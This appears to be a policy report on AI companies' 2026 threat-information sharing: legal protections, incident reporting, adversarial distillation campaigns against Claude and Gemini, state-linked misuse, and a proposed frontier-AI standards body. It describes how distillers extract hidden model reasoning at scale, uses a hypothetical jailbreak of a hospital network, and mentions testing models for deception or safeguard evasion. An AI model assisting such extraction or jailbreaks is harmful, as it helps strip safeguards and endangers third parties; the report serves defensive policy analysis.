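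The Act shields companies that meet its conditions from certain lawsuits and from antitrust liability. Information they give to the federal government is also exempt from public records requests and retains any legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns that these protections are not automatic, and that companies should not assume that a report sent through an intermediary counts as sharing with the government.

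The Act covers some of the Forum's three categories better than others. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, which might describe a jailbreak. An attacker's internet address is an ordinary indicator. But a test showing that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus is not evidence of a cyberattack, so a company could not safely rely on the Act when sharing the result. Such results have the weakest legal protection of the three categories, though they are probably the most commercially sensitive.

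Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods, with some further gaps. A law approved on 2 September 2026 set the current expiry date of 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 8 December the House introduced a temporary spending bill that would extend the Act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

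Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with AI. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A longer renewal may be easier in 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate. Matishak expects the committee's next chair to be Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

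The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. Experts had warned that sharing would stop when the law first expired. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), some companies said they would keep sharing, while others declined to answer. A year later Daniel had not seen "too much change" in the amount of sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His evidence comes from established cybersecurity companies that already trusted one another. AI developers have had less time to build such relationships, so a long lapse could affect them more.

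Another source of protection has weakened. The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council where infrastructure companies could discuss incidents with officials and one another under liability protection. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Companies can still attend, but their lawyers have more reason to advise them to say little.

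### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief covers information sharing, incident reporting and incident response (containing an incident and recovering from it). To see how the three differ, suppose a criminal uses a new jailbreak to make a model break into a hospital's network.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
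| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After the event, within a set period | As soon as the company identifies the incident |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments | The company and a designated authority | Mainly the company's own teams, with outside help if necessary |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Limiting the damage and recovering |
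| In the hospital case | Sending the jailbreak to other developers | Notifying the authority if the event meets the legal definition | Closing the account, repairing the filter and helping the hospital |

Reporting an incident, sharing information about it and responding to it cannot replace one another. An authority may receive the report on time but have nobody who can help the hospital. Other developers may block the jailbreak while the hospital is still offline. The Forum therefore recommends that institutions build the capacity to respond at the same time as they create duties to report, and that they name staff and agree on procedures before a crisis.

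The Forum also wants laws to define a reportable incident precisely. If the definition is too broad, officials receive so many reports that they may miss the serious ones. If it is vague, companies will interpret it differently and nobody can compare their figures. The Forum would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels, where a company can discuss them without admitting to an offence.

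This is sensible for individual near misses but could hide a pattern. Suppose each of the six companies narrowly stops a similar attempt to get help with a pathogen, and no single attempt is serious enough to report. The Forum's members could recognise the pattern if they shared their cases, but the government might not know it exists. Sending an authority regular summaries without company names would reduce this problem and still protect candid discussion.

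The Forum makes a similar point about deadlines. A company that has to report an incident within a day may not yet know the cause, and its first account may be wrong. Legislators could accept a short notice first and a fuller report later. A long deadline for everything would suit companies better than the people endangered by an attack.

The March 2025 agreement fits almost entirely in the first column of the table. Members can use shared information to prepare their own response plans, but the Frontier Model Forum has not described any duty to act together during an incident. At a workshop on 14 May held by NIST, the US government's standards institute, the Forum said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Such reporting may become part of SAFA's work.

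A White House task force discussed the same questions on 12 November 2026. It considered standards for how developers report incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters report, reported no new rule or legal protection.

### A new centre or better use of existing ones

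The proposed AI-ISAC would connect AI developers with the organisations that attackers target. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to problems such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models. The Forum's agreement has no public route for sharing information with power companies or hospitals, but an ISAC could provide one.

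In February 2026 officials were circulating a draft plan with several options. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group" later. The Forum's members already had their own arrangement, and Muncaster reported that another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced its findings exchange that August. Further delay would leave the government with more separate channels to connect.

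Meserole argued in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Many developers already talk privately to CAISI, the Forum's members can talk to one another, and other industries have ISACs. He thought building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution.

The Forum's history supports his point about speed. Companies that had all chosen to join the same organisation still took about twenty months to get from a founding promise to a signed agreement. A centre with dozens of members and several federal agencies would need to settle the same questions about confidentiality and competition, and would probably take longer. The Forum also has an interest in this argument, because a successful AI-ISAC could take over part of its work.

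Existing channels work less well when information has to reach more than one group. Other developers may not learn of a dangerous capability if its developer tells only CAISI, and the government may not learn of it if the developer tells only the Forum's members. Logan Graham of Anthropic told lawmakers that the industry would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government, and that companies also needed ways to warn one another, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

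The government has added to these channels. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through its existing partnership with industry, which also explains what the agency will do with that information. On 14 July 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War.

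GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software flaws, uses frontier AI to sort them and remove duplicates, and passes selected ones to an established system at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs. By the end of July, the government had not explained what confidentiality companies could expect. The clearinghouse is not a substitute for the agreement or an AI-ISAC, because it deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in other software, whereas the Forum's exchange is largely about flaws in AI models and the people who exploit them.

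The largest gap in information sharing is in biology. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that cyber defenders at least have established ways to share unclassified information, while the government and industry have no equivalent for biological risks. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a biological weapon and what they lack, while developers know what their models can do and what users have asked them. Neither side can judge the danger well without the other's information, but much of the government's is classified.

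Hersman proposes a threat fusion centre to combine the two kinds of information. She notes related suggestions from three research organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for AI risk information, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with frontier developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends more information sharing with the industry. As an example of what happens without such arrangements, she cites the Fable 5 dispute, in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along.

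The best arrangement depends on who can act on a warning. The Forum is well placed to share a jailbreak among developers, who all have models to fix. An AI-ISAC would be more useful for warning hospitals and utilities, which cannot join the Forum. Sharing classified intelligence about biological weapons requires secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and neither the Forum's agreement nor an ordinary ISAC is designed for that.

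A new centre would not by itself remove the legal limits, because the main protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, not from an organisation's status as an ISAC. For now, this favours Meserole's approach. Companies that already trusted one another kept sharing information even when the law lapsed, while a new centre would have to recruit its first members without knowing how long their protection would last.

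## 2026: threat intelligence and joint action against adversaries

The information-sharing agreement gave the Forum's members a way to warn one another about attackers. In 2026, three of them began using the Forum to detect competitors they suspected of copying their models through distillation. AI companies routinely use distillation on their own models, so the dispute is mostly about permission, scale and what happens to the safeguards.

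### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student until it tends to give similar ones. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives several ordinary uses, such as making a model small enough for a personal device or adapting it to a specialised field.

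A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Suppose a teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The teacher's owner can see all three numbers and train the student to match them by minimising

Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher picked, and would need about 100 tries to estimate the 70% figure to within roughly five percentage points. The outsider can still train the student on the chosen words, but each answer contains less information, so the job takes more of them.

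An answer is more useful if it includes the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then also learn how to reach the answer. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users. According to the Forum, distillers try to extract this reasoning, ask the teacher to criticise other reasoning, or use the teacher to grade answers. A student can improve by trial and reward from thousands of these grades without ever seeing an example answer.

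### When companies call it an attack

Adversarial distillation means training on the outputs of another company's model at scale and against its terms of service. A company may distil its own models, or an open model whose licence allows it. The Forum's brief calls the people who carry out adversarial distillation "malicious actors", which groups a company that wants a cheaper chatbot with someone who wants help with a weapon. Both may have broken the same contract, but they pose very different dangers. Fortune (2026) also asked where "industry standard practice begins".

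A single request is rarely enough to identify a distillation attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt that any office worker might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

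### The February disclosures

OpenAI and Google both raised the problem on 12 February 2026. In a memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising it privately about a year earlier, after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

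Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It did not name a culprit, but it attributed distillation attempts in general to companies and researchers worldwide.

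Anthropic went furthest, naming three Chinese labs on 23 February and reporting that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs would have been breaking its regional rules as well as its ban on this kind of training.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab wanted | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
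| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request records that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills of AI agents | Request records that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of software tools | Request records, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

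DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much each lab gained, because a model could learn more from 150,000 well-chosen reasoning problems than from a million routine ones.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Defenders who shared information once a month would have been far too slow to respond to such a change.

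Outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust because only Anthropic can see the records. Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. That corroboration makes a simple mistake less likely, but it is less independent than a court's finding would be because the other companies may also be competing with the accused.

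### Alibaba and the Chinese replies

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. According to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. That was more than the three February campaigns combined.

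On 25 June, the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation. He called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic, in which a leader denies others the means it used to get ahead.

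Tian is right that distillation is common, but Anthropic accepts this. It objects to fake accounts and violations of its terms, which Alibaba could admit or deny. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. American developers trained their models on a great deal of text without the owners' permission, and they now object when others train on their models' output without permission.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls. According to the analysis, a technical dispute has become coordinated action by the US government and industry, driven by unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

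### April 2026: three rivals compare evidence

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In February, Anthropic was already sending technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It published its accusations on the same day the Forum published its brief, which explained the technique but named no attacker.

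Comparing evidence helps because bulk use of a model often has an innocent explanation. Suppose one in 20 customers who send unusually repetitive requests is a distiller, and that a company's test flags 90% of distillers and 10% of innocent customers. A customer the test flags has only a 32% chance of being a distiller. If a second company's equally accurate test independently flags the same customer, the chance rises to 81%.

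Real tests would not be fully independent, because a business sorting a million documents might send repetitive requests to two AI companies and trigger false alarms at both. Companies would therefore learn more from sharing why they suspect a user than from lists of suspects.

The exchange was still limited in April because the companies were unsure what antitrust law let them share, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which cites Bloomberg. In a footnote to his June testimony, Meserole asked specifically for clearer guidance on adversarial distillation.

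The Forum's work on distillation is harder to trace to its founding aims than sharing jailbreaks is. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies mentioned sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards, but not about competitors copying a model's abilities. Someone distilling a model may never send a request that a safeguard would block. The Forum links distillation to its remit through the danger posed by the copied model, so the case for including it depends on how serious that danger is.

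### What the Forum, its members and governments each do

The Forum passes information between its members under the March 2025 agreement. It has no customers, so it cannot close accounts itself. Each member decides whether a warning justifies action.

| Task | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | Runs a confidential channel | Supply and receive the warnings | Has promised to tell companies about actors and their tactics |
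| Stop the activity | No direct role | Close accounts, check identities and protect models' reasoning | Recommends defences |
| Name those responsible | Has named nobody in its brief | Anthropic and OpenAI have named labs | Has named companies |
| Punish them | No power | Can withdraw service or sue | Can restrict trade and, under some laws, impose sanctions |

Each company still handles much of the defence itself, as Anthropic's response in February shows. It built systems to detect distillation and coordinated accounts. It tightened identity checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. Google has defences that can reduce the performance of a model trained on its models' outputs.

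Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor its members have documented a joint operation, in which several companies would agree on a target and act against it together, for instance by closing its accounts on the same day. The Forum's publications up to the end of July 2026 include one brief on distillation but no account of such an operation. The companies might keep a joint operation secret to protect their methods, but Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of what they did separately. The public evidence therefore suggests that the companies detect adversaries together but each acts only on its own service.

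The US government became more involved on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give officials 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out such campaigns. It would also create a public list of attackers and allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions.

A day later the White House released a memo by Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology. Kratsios blamed organisations based mainly in China for deliberate copying on an industrial scale, according to PBS (2026). He also promised that the administration would help companies coordinate their defences and would explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department then reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

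Just Security argues that private defences cannot stop the campaigns because the labs behind them gain a lot and risk little, and that only the government can impose penalties large enough to deter them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also describes industry's defences as necessary but insufficient. If the government follows this advice, information that companies gathered to protect their services could help officials sanction a competitor. A mistaken warning would then do much more damage than a wrongly closed account, and the accused company would need a way to challenge it.

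### State-linked hackers in the companies' reports

Members also gather threat intelligence about people who use their models to attack others. Google's February report linked misuse of Gemini to government-backed groups from four countries. An Iranian group researched people it wanted to deceive and invented convincing personas to approach them. A North Korean group profiled defence and cybersecurity companies, and a Chinese group used Gemini to analyse software flaws and plan tests against specific American targets. Google also found malware that used Gemini to write part of its code.

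Google closed the accounts and used what it learned to improve Gemini's refusals. It had not yet seen any of these groups gain a breakthrough ability. Three months later, the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale application".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers and propaganda institutions. One was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users, and others were surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it does not describe a joint operation.

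The report has chapters on seven kinds of harm. Those on cyber, influence and surveillance operations fill more than 100 pages, and the chapter on distillation comes last. This is some evidence that companies don't collect threat intelligence mainly to protect their products from copying. Anthropic loses no intellectual property when a government uses Claude to watch dissidents, although it does have a reputation to protect.

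Other developers can use these reports to look for similar behaviour on their own services. The reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

### Project Glasswing

Companies can also help potential victims before an attack. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from general use because of its hacking ability. Several of the partners belong to the Forum, but Anthropic, not the Forum, runs the programme.

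A defender first uses such a model to look for flaws that a criminal could exploit. The model can then help to rank the flaws, write repairs and test them, as Meserole explained to the House subcommittee in June. The organisation still has to install the repairs, which can take a long time in a hospital or water company with few technical staff. If the model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the list of unrepaired flaws grows and the systems do not necessarily become safer.

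The programme gives defenders a temporary advantage. Anthropic published its technical account of Mythos Preview on 7 April, and on 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing's partners therefore had about two months before other customers could use a comparable model, and they kept their advantage for longer in the abilities that the safeguards blocked.

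The value of that advantage depends on how far ahead Mythos was. Meserole told the subcommittee that its abilities followed a long trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best model would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later, and Mythos scored 93%. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The two findings are compatible because a general software engineering test does not measure how well a model can break into a system. Epoch's finding is more relevant to Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

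OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, and Microsoft developed its own system that uses several models to find flaws. Because these programmes are separate, each company chooses whom it trusts, and a small utility that wants the best defensive tools may have to persuade several companies that it is legitimate. A shared method of checking applicants would save it time.

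### The June testimony and the missing safeguards

Meserole's testimony of 4 June linked cyber defence to distillation. He said that a student model gains the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. He warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their AI development, and that groups linked to their governments could then use the improved models against the United States. He also warned that if a developer released a distilled model openly, anyone could misuse it without interference.

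The explanation for the missing safeguards is plausible. A frontier model is protected partly by its training to refuse dangerous requests and partly by the filters and account checks around it. The student model cannot learn the filters from the teacher's answers. It could learn to refuse if its training data contained refusals, but a developer collecting answers about programming has little reason to send requests the teacher would refuse, such as for help with a weapon.

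Google's February report describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to support its hacking. Gemini refused to help it create prohibited tools, and Google disabled its accounts. If the group ran an equally capable open model on its own computers, there would be no account to disable, and it could retrain the model to stop refusing.

The testimony's evidence does not fully support its argument. To show the general danger of distillation, Meserole cites the February disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which fund the Forum. To show that openly released models are misused, he cites a think-tank article on DeepSeek and notes that attackers have used DeepSeek in cyberattacks. But attackers have also used Gemini and Claude, so this does not show that the attacks depended on missing safeguards.

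A better test would give the same harmful requests to a distilled model, its teacher, and a similar model trained without the teacher's outputs. Meserole cites no such comparison. Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model answered many more cyber misuse requests than closed frontier models did. This is consistent with the concern, but they did not test whether distillation was the cause.

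A developer that distills a model can skip the safety work, but it can also add safeguards afterward. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used Claude's answers to train its own models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, which suggests that a lab can restrict its models when it wants to. The danger therefore depends heavily on who distills a model and how they release the result.

Meserole went too far when he said that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without parallel work on distillation. A hospital that repairs a flaw is safer from everyone who might exploit it, including users of a distilled model. Distillation could shorten the time for repairs, but the repairs would still help.

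### Revenue and national advantage

The accusers have an obvious interest in stopping distillation, because a competitor that copies an ability cheaply can offer it at a lower price. The companies acknowledge this. OpenAI complained of free-riding, and Google called distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Google also made a narrower claim than the Forum's, saying that the danger falls mainly on developers and service providers, so distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk.

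Anthropic is just as explicit about national advantage. It says it supports export controls on chips to preserve America's lead in AI, and argues that distillation helps Chinese labs close the gap. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for the controls. The controls would look less effective if Chinese labs had caught up through their own research, so Anthropic's account of how they caught up also supports its policy position.

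The accusations may still be true and the risk real. Closing a fraudulent account can both protect a company's revenue and keep a dangerous ability from spreading. The motives do matter for deciding which cases deserve the Forum's attention. It is hard to see how a lab threatens public safety by copying a model's customer service skills, though this harms the model's owner, while a lab that copies advanced hacking skills and releases them openly threatens many other people.

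The Forum partly recognises this distinction in its brief. It warns that distilled skills in science and coding could increase the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and asks for defences that do not obstruct legitimate research. But the brief also covers general reasoning and image processing, and sets no threshold of danger below which copying is only a commercial matter. With such a threshold, members could use their safety channel for the dangerous cases and have their lawyers handle the rest.

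Treating all distillers alike would also make the safety argument more convincing. Google saw attempts from all over the world, while the labs that American companies and officials have publicly named are Chinese. That may be because the Chinese campaigns are much larger. But a student model without safeguards is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based. A safety body should therefore be as ready to act against an American distiller as a Chinese one.

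### Larger campaigns and an official accusation

The reported scale grew quickly over the summer. Anthropic's September report attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them between May and July, about nine times the total for the three February campaigns combined. This period overlaps with the one in Anthropic's June accusation, so the two Alibaba totals should not be added together.

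Anthropic accused seven China-based labs in all of distillation attacks on Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The article also reported that labs had harvested other users' exchanges with Claude. Companies can close a lab's accounts but have much less control over conversations that third parties collect and sell. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this the harder problem.

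Two days before Anthropic's report, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and concluded that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Until then, most of the public evidence had come from the companies making the accusations. The agencies may have other sources, so their agreement makes the accusations more credible.

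The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Just Security had written earlier in the year that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot establish it. A lab might collect billions of words from Claude and still get most of its model's ability from its own data, engineering and computing power.

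Two details in the advisory also need explaining. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the distillation period they give. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model openly under a permissive licence, and the Forum's brief counts distillation under such a licence as authorised.

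These problems do not undermine the whole advisory, and one of its claims bears directly on safety. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic says in its September report that only one of the misuse cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that it was a distillation case. Distillers therefore had access to a more capable model than the hackers in the report used. This does not show that they copied its most dangerous abilities, since the agencies list Moonshot's targets as software engineering, mathematics and training methods.

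The agencies recommended that companies compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models. The Forum's members include three of the largest cloud providers, but not the resellers or the developer of Grok, another model that the agencies say Chinese labs distilled. The Forum's planned pilot with other frontier developers could close some of the gap.

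The agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This would make the copied data less useful, but it could harm innocent customers. A researcher wrongly suspected of distillation may rely on the slightly worse answers, whereas losing an account would at least alert them to a problem. If companies also acted on one another's warnings, the researcher could get worse answers from several models at once and be unable to detect the problem by comparing them.

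Martindale reported that by 18 September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Companies in the Forum can share evidence and close accounts, but they cannot negotiate with Beijing or control how their own government uses their accusations.

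## July to December 2026: plans for a standards authority

In the summer of 2026 the US government held up new models from two of the Forum's members without a published procedure. After the export-control order on Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the model's return. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Both companies thought the government was overreacting. The disputes gave developers a commercial reason to want written rules for testing new models, even if those rules might delay a release.

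### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry.

The body would choose benchmarks and decide how well a model must score on them to count as frontier-class. Developers of such models would submit each new one up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

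Hassabis expects tests to go out of date quickly, so he would have the body update them perhaps every three months. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them hidden from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them. The review period of "up to" 30 days has no minimum. A developer that handed over its model two days before release would still comply with the wording, though testers could do little in that time.

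He also mentions that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This would be a much greater power, and the Forum has never had such a role.

The essay proposes board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives. In his interview with Axios, Hassabis called for an independent majority on the board and said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. He also warned that within 18 months, openly released models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

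Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis and the heads of the other two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all supported outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems. Amodei wanted that body to be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft, while Hassabis preferred an organisation that industry funds and the government supervises.

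### How FINRA regulates brokers

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator that American stockbrokers must join if they deal with the public. Its examiners check firms' records and conduct against rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved.

If the examiners find a serious breach, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case. The firm can settle or defend itself before a hearing panel. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it from the business. The government supports FINRA's authority by requiring firms to join and by reviewing the penalties.

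FINRA's members fund it, but public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article warns that this majority can weaken over time if the public representatives develop conflicts of interest.

Critics think FINRA is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG, which advises law firms in securities disputes, used only public information, so FINRA may have had reasons that SLCG could not see. Even so,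 a self-regulator with strong legal powers may hesitate to use them.

A broker's examiner also has an easier job than an AI tester would, because the examiner can compare a firm's accounts with a written rule. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes its model.

### The administration's draft and its opponents

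Within days, the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a draft that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Under the draft, an independent regulator would test models and report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

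The administration hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI developers, which wanted the government to be more consistent. Both industries would help set the standards. The draft did not specify how the regulator would assess models, who would pay for it or what the SEC's role would be.

Kahn attributes the choice of the SEC to its explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, which he believes no other federal agency has. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a comparable body for futures brokers. A bigger problem is that the SEC's authority covers only the securities business, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could make an AI developer join such a body.

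People who rarely agree supported the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed licensing AI, thought it was better than direct government regulation.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed new AI regulation, and at an event on 14 September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", phoned Huang on stage during the event, The Straits Times reported. Both executives had commercial reasons to object, though that does not settle whether they were right. A coordinated slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's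 chips, and Meta would face tests that its competitors had helped to design.

The draft executive order then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support within the administration, while 李 attributes it to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' opposition may have influenced officials. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

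### The three companies go ahead

The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate testing and auditing (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies planned to launch SAFA without government oversight.

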